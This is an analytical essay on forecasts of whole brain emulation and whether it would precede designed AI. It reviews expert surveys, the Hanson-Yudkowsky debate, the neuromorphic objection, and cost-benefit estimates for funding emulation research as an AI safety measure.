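In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 29% of respondents selected emulation as an approach to machine intelligence, the same share that selected evolutionary algorithms. Cognitive science led with 48%, and 42% selected algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, so drawing on knowledge of the brain was more popular than emulating it. Respondents could select emulation without giving a date for it or believing that a complete emulation would ever exist. The survey found no relevant correlation between the approaches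 people chose and the years they gave for machine intelligence, for which the overall median was 2040.

The overall figure hides a sharp division between the groups:

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Share naming emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 46% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 0% |
| All four groups | 170 | 31% | 29% |

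About two thirds of the respondents who chose emulation in Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended the two Oxford conferences, one of which the pair had organised and the other hosted. The remaining groups were attendees of a philosophy conference and members of a Greek AI association. The survey is decent evidence that people around the Oxford institute took emulation seriously, and that leading AI researchers did not see it as a main route to their goal. Neither group had any special knowledge of how long brain scanning would take.

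### Neuroscientists on worm, mouse and human

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed a much more relevant group, neuroscientists, in 2024. The respondents were 33 researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3%). About three quarters of the respondents in each group completed the survey, for which they received $75 or $20.

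The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that replicates its internal causal structure closely enough to behave indistinguishably from "the biological version on which it was based". This definition comes close to requiring a copy of an individual, which is more demanding than a generic emulation. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species.

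| Species | 10% confident (median) | 50% confident (median) | 90% confident (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list that rose in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who thought 2112 was the most likely year would have had to round it to 2125.

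The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, but the median probability that an emulation could even in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour was only 62%, given a complete structural map and detailed recordings from the same animal. Given the map and only general knowledge of the species' neurons, it was 40%. The medians may reflect different people, but some respondents probably had a looser idea of emulation in mind when they estimated dates. In written comments, some complained that the term was ambiguous.

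Medians can also hide disagreement. Survey respondents estimated the probability that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and the median of 41% was close to neither cluster.

The low response rate matters less than it might, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and gave emulation enthusiasts no particular reason to reply. One of the surveyors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, whose field is the preservation of people after death, but the answers were hardly favourable to that cause. Respondents knew far more about brains than the AI researchers did, but studying memory or modelling a circuit is quite different from building a whole-brain model, which very few people have tried.

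### Recent dates from people closer to the work

Schons gives the most specific recent forecast. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, could exist between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars.

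His error bars are very wide. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer. The date for a human emulation therefore ranges from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, and the whole range depends on the small brain working first. He bases the estimates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts. They apply to generic emulations, since he expects modellers to combine data from many individuals, and he considers the transfer of a whole identity even more speculative.

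The budget looks low, since his own estimate for the first human connectome exceeds it. Mapping costs would have to fall considerably in the meantime, or the difference would have to lie within the tenfold error bar.

Recording neural activity is a more serious difficulty. Sampling all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times what the best optical recordings achieve. Schons doesn't expect anyone to close this gap soon. His dates for mouse and human emulations therefore rely on inferring activity from structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

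He also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. The timeline depends heavily on whether he is right, since the 2026 memo that assumes superintelligent help gives the time for the remaining steps in months.

David Dalrymple, who had abandoned the worm project Nemaload, later presented a faster route to human uploading. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of his proposal, quotes him as calling it the first concrete plan he had seen that might achieve human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He said only that the plan might work, and he assumed unlimited funding, so this is an estimate of the earliest possible date. He could have made it while thinking uploads before 2040 unlikely.

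### Whether the date has come closer

Müller and Bostrom note that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Forecasts of emulation don't show such a regular pattern.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Expected date | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle | 1989 | Human wiring map | 1999 to 2009 | 10 to 20 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Copy of a particular person | End of the 2030s | About 35 |
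| Markram | 2009 | Working model of a human brain | 2019 | 10 |
| Sandberg's model | 2014 | Human emulation | 2064, if it arrives at all | 50 |
| Neuroscientists, median | 2024 | Human emulation, strictly defined | 2125 | About 100 |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s to late 2090s | Over 20 to over 70 |

The predicted wait varies much more with the forecaster than with the year of the forecast, so the table can't show whether expectations have shortened. Comparing forecasts of the same event is more informative, and in the following cases the predicted date has moved back by at least as many years as have passed. In 1989 Merkle thought a map of the human brain's wiring was 10 to 20 years away and would cost less than $1 billion. The current estimate is about $100 billion, and nobody has started. For the worm, Dalrymple predicted two or three years in 2011, while the median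 among neuroscientists in 2024 was about two decades. Hanson estimated about a century in 2008 and again after 2016.

The reconstructions Merkle could cite covered a few hundred neurons, while the 2024 fly map covers about 140,000. Despite this progress, the early forecasters mostly underestimated how much work remained.

Practical experience did not obviously improve anyone's forecast. Markram and Dalrymple both ran projects, and both missed the very early dates they predicted. People who think a goal is close are more likely to start a project to reach it, and they then have to persuade funders that it is close. The neuroscientists had less to gain from an early date, though a respondent who names 2125 will never be held accountable for it. Schons's forecast for the fly or the fish is more useful in this respect, since anyone can check it by 2034 and his dates for larger brains depend on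 it.

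## Why emulation was expected to rival or precede designed AI

Most forecasts now put human brain emulation decades away, while designed AI advances month by month. Around 2008, it was far less clear which would come first. Some of the people who had thought hardest about advanced AI expected the first machine with human-level intelligence to be a copy of a human brain, while others in the same small circle thought this very unlikely. The order mattered to both sides because an emulated person and a program written from scratch might behave very differently once they became powerful.

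### The case for copying

The argument that emulation would come first has four premises:

- Human brains exist, so a physical system can have human-level intelligence.
- Copying a working system takes less insight than designing a new one.
- Researchers can measure what copying requires, such as the resolution of the scan and the speed of the computer.
- Computers get cheaper whether or not anyone works on emulation.

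Sandberg and Bostrom described emulation as a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal, but wrote that for AI "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success".

Some of these arguments support designed AI just as much. Brains show that intelligence is possible, whether it is copied or designed, and cheaper computers help anyone writing demanding software. Emulation is easier to forecast because its progress can be measured, but the remaining work may still take a long time, and the roadmap had no measure for the step from a scan to working neurons. The case for emulation therefore depends mostly on the claim that copying a brain takes less insight than designing an AI.

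Hanson had argued in *If Uploads Come First* that brain emulation could precede designed AI. The brain is one of the most complex systems known, so designing something equally capable might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers could match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Neuroscientists might also learn to model small units such as synapses or cells without understanding how the whole brain is organised. Physics is local and brains tolerate small disturbances, so he thought a good enough model of each unit should exist, though it might be hard to find.

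He compared this to porting a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port software without understanding it, but has to understand the language it is written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of neurons and synapses, and people who model worms and flies still know only parts of it.

In his 1994 article, Hanson explored what would follow if designed AI turned out to be hard. He considered this scenario rather likely but did not try to prove it. He was more definite by 2008, when the roadmap came out, and called emulation the most likely route to artificial intelligence.

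### Two dates from two methods

That year Hanson argued the matter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates the main exchange to late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, with a second round in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They mostly disagreed about "foom", the possibility that a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Whether emulation or designed AI would arrive first was a side issue. Hanson put the chance of such a sudden leap at under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. He described their disagreement about emulation as modest.

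Hanson expected emulation to come before hand-coded AI because trend projections suggested that emulation would take two to six decades, while most veteran AI researchers thought success with hand-coded AI was many decades off. Elsewhere he allowed a century for emulation.

Hanson later asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability AI had covered in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

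But he used a different method for each technology. For emulation, he projected trends in computing and scanning, and more or less assumed that the cell models would be ready in time. For AI, he extrapolated from researchers' impressions of their own progress. If he had asked people who model worms how far they had come in 20 years, he might well have got a date centuries away for emulation too. If he had projected hardware trends for AI, as Kurzweil did, he would have got a much earlier date for AI.

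### Yudkowsky's bird

Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued for the opposite order in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He took an extreme proposal as his target, namely that scientists should scan a person and upgrade the copy to superhuman intelligence before anybody built an AI. He thought AI would come first for these reasons:

1. An emulation has to reproduce every biological accident that affects the brain's processing, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself contains.
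2. Such a detailed scan would probably require molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), which would also make computers enormously more powerful.
3. For years before the first full scan, researchers would have had very detailed pictures of working brain circuits and would have been learning from them.
4. Upgrading the copy without driving it mad would require an excellent understanding of what each part of the brain does.

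By the time uploading became possible, the world would have far more computing power than AI needs and probably better cognitive science too. Yudkowsky compared the proposal to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which might be possible but would be harder than building the 747.

His point about computing has held up well. According to the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, one human emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 10,000 to 40,000). The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. This comparison somewhat favors AI because it leaves out the much larger amount of computing needed to train the model.

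Nanotechnology has turned out to matter less than Yudkowsky expected. Current plans for scanning a whole brain do without it, and he noted that Merkle thought fairly ordinary imaging might be enough. His point about upgrading applies only to the extreme proposal he was criticising. An ordinary emulation of an ordinary person needs no upgrade, so the bird analogy is much weaker against Hanson than against that proposal.

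### The neuromorphic objection

His third reason, about learning from brain circuits, became the most influential objection. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes neuromorphic AI, which is loosely based on the principles of the brain, from both emulation and AI built from the ground up. The objection is that research towards emulation would produce enough knowledge to build neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation.

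The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on such questions after its 2011 conference. Participants gave an 85% probability that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation, according to *Mind uploading*, an encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG). They reasoned that emulating a brain requires understanding what its components do as well as the technical skill to reproduce neurons. People who discussed the workshop's report online added that evolution has already shaped neurons into good material for intelligence, and that researchers will be able to simulate the simpler parts of the brain before the whole.

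Hanson's comparison of emulation to porting software suggests that researchers might copy a brain without understanding it well enough to build other kinds of AI. The encyclopedia article makes a similar point about Microsoft Windows, which is hard to reverse-engineer even though people wrote it. A sceptical reader of the workshop's report argued that having good models of neurons doesn't give you a brain-like AI, just as having transistors doesn't give you an ordinary one.

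Hanson and the workshop differ over how much researchers must learn about how the brain works before they can emulate it. Shiu's model of fly feeding needed little theory of how the brain works, which supports Hanson's view, while Lappalainen's team had to know what the fly's visual circuit was for, which supports the workshop's. It would be hard to justify a figure as precise as 85% with this evidence, and the figure is best read as the opinion of one invited group.

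Sandberg and Bostrom held a middle position, arguing that emulation needs only a little functional understanding but that AI might overtake it. They also noted that if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules, the result might serve as a general learning system, which would effectively be neuromorphic AI.

The wider community was just as divided. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* sorts some of the speakers into two groups. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel talked about building AI synthetically, while Sandberg, Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers talked about brain emulation. Outside this community, emulation had few supporters, and none among the highly cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey.

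### Why the order mattered

Many people hoped emulation would come first because an emulated person would start out with human motives. Salamon (2011) reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of workshop participants informally polled at the 2009 Singularity Summit believed emulation would be a safer route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability across most tasks).

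Yudkowsky accepted that a kind human has a moral complexity that programmers would struggle to write down. But he expected emulations to have human weaknesses, including resentment of exploitation and a tendency to go slowly insane in unfamiliar conditions. He also thought programmers could design an AI to stay stable as it improved itself, which evolution never did for the brain.

Neuromorphic AI might not even have familiar motives. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that an AI built from only a few key insights about brains could be very unlike a human. Anyone who funded emulation for the sake of safety therefore risked getting a neuromorphic AI with an unfamiliar mind instead.

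Copying also raised worries about wages. Hanson gave the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to make copies of herself as long as each can earn enough to find life worth living. The copies need no childhood or training, so they can start work at once. Even if very few uploads think this way, they keep copying until lawyers' wages fall to about the lowest any upload will accept. Total wealth rises, but most people who work for a living lose out.

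In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman, who wrote on AI risk, argued that copying could also concentrate power. A government could scan a few loyal experts, test copies of them to destruction, and regularly restore the rest from saved versions to keep their values from drifting. It would then have a workforce of millions who shared its aims. Any improvement these workers made to the emulation software would make the whole workforce cheaper to run, and the leading project could pull further ahead.

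Hanson thought this paranoid. He expected information to leak between projects, as it usually does, and doubted that copies would stay united, since even twins fight. He also argued that a firm gains no special advantage from using its own emulated researchers, because it gives up the income from renting them out. The economist James Miller added that a lagging firm with good prospects could borrow money to catch up. Shulman replied that the leader might keep its methods secret, and that lenders could not count on the courts to collect from a project that had become more powerful than the state.

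Hanson's arguments are convincing for ordinary markets, and Shulman's for a world where governments seize the technology or property rights fail. But Shulman's scenario also requires a lot of spare hardware. All the AI chips in the world could now run between 440 and 2,000 emulations, depending on the estimated number of chips and how compactly they store the synapses, so a project that emulated a brain today could not assemble a workforce of millions.

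Shulman also expected that soon after emulations arrived, they would build designed AI. He imagined emulated researchers who could do a hundred years of study in eight hours, about 110,000 times faster than real time. The 2026 memo puts the limit at roughly five times real time with current connections between chips. If emulations had come first on such hardware, the period before designed AI might have lasted much longer than he supposed.

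Hanson also expected programmers to find shortcuts that would reduce the computation emulations needed by several orders of magnitude, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the mind they were running. Event-driven updating, which cuts the arithmetic for a five-compartment model by a factor of roughly 14 to 47, suggests that large reductions are possible without such understanding, though not yet as large as Hanson expected.

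By 2011 the hopes of the 2009 poll had faded. Participants in that year's workshop leaned very narrowly towards the view that speeding up emulation research would increase the risk from AI. The deciding factor was timing, because the research would probably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Still, they gave only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first.

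Some readers of the workshop's report still preferred to wait for emulation. They argued that emulated researchers could spend thousands of subjective years working on making AI safe. Others objected that careless AI developers would also have emulations and gain just as much time. Waiting would help only if the cautious group controlled most of the emulations, or if whoever controlled them was in no hurry to build anything more powerful.

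### What came instead

Designed AI has pulled far ahead of emulation by training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, a method that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had emphasised. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, dates the turning point to 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet showed how much graphics chips could improve neural networks, an old technique. The computing power used in leading training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

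The retrospective compares several of the pair's predictions with what happened:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which comes first? | Emulation, by a small margin | Designed AI | Designed AI is far ahead |
| What drives progress in AI? | Mostly hardware and accumulated content | Mostly better algorithms | Both matter, but hardware was essential |
| Can AI projects share their advances? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Yes, and most now use similar networks |
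| Is a hand-built database of facts promising? | Yes | No | No |

Yudkowsky was right that designed AI would come before emulation, but he had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson was right that hardware was important but wrongly expected it to favour emulation. The case for emulation relied partly on cheaper computing, which AI developers could use immediately, whereas emulation researchers needed data that no computer could supply. The retrospective gives Yudkowsky only a little credit for predicting the order, since both men had given very wide ranges of dates.

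More recent forecasts suggest that designed AI will arrive well before emulation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Schons's earliest date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and the median neuroscientist's is 2125. Even if these AI forecasts are twenty years too early, designed AI would probably still come first.

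Whether this vindicates the neuromorphic objection depends on how one interprets it. Artificial neural networks take their name and basic idea from the brain, so they could be called neuromorphic by Eth's loose definition. But the workshop had predicted that knowledge gained on the way to emulation would make brain-like AI possible, and that did not happen. AlexNet came twelve years before the complete fly map. Schons points out that language models process information with a different architecture from the brain's, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping wings. Deep learning looks more like a separate route that borrowed a simple idea from neuroscience early on and then developed mostly independently.

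The objection could still apply to future research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, because developers could use the partial results to make AI more capable. But the 2026 memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI and this sum would be a small part of neuroscience funding.

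### Whether emulation can still help

The same memo contains the strongest case against funding emulation for safety. Its writer expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, long before a human brain is emulated. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, the remaining laboratory work on emulation would realistically take at least another year. By then, most of the decisions that emulations were supposed to improve would already have been made.

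Emulations would also be expensive advisers. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation runs at one to five times natural speed, an hour of its thinking costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional who charges $200. By comparison, an AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents.

Supporters could answer that they want a trustworthy person, not cheap labour. But scanning would kill the volunteer, and a small error in the rules for how synapses change might act like a drug taken for years. The copy could seem normal at first and then drift. The memo's writer also doubts that anyone needs an emulation as a record of human values, since researchers can interview living people and language models have already been trained on a great deal of moral writing. This objection is weaker if the aim is to have somebody reflect on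 a hard question for a very long time. The writer mostly leaves that use aside because it concerns the period after the transition.

The best remaining case involves an international moratorium on advanced AI, during which emulations could catch up. Suppose that the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, that emulations take *T* months to build, and that earlier research saves Δ months. The research makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed within those last Δ months, and the chance of that is

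e^(−*hT*) × (1 − e^(−*h*Δ)), or at most about Δ ÷ (e*T*).

The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, so the chance that it gets emulations ready in time is at most 0.9%. The memo lowers this to 0.3% because a very fragile moratorium would collapse before the emulations were ready, and a very stable one would leave plenty of time without the extra research. It then multiplies by a 1% chance that such a moratorium happens and that emulations are useful during it, and by a ten-percentage-point reduction in catastrophic risk if they arrive in time, which gives three chances in a million.

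Smaller grants are better value by this estimate. The first $10 million would save half as much time for a tenth of the money. According to the memo, that might be worth spending, but $1 billion would not be. The estimated benefit is proportional to the 1% chance of a useful moratorium, which is little more than a guess, so someone who put the chance at 10% would estimate ten times the benefit. The estimate of 0.3 months is also open to dispute, because it assumes that researchers can make little progress on the rules of learning and change in neurons until they have help from very advanced AI. If experiments on fish and flies worked out some of those rules earlier, the saving could be larger.

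Schons began working on emulation mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI. He hoped that models which took their thought and behaviour directly from human brains would share human values. Because AI is advancing so fast, he is now less certain of this, and he puts more weight on how emulations could help neuroscience and mental health research.
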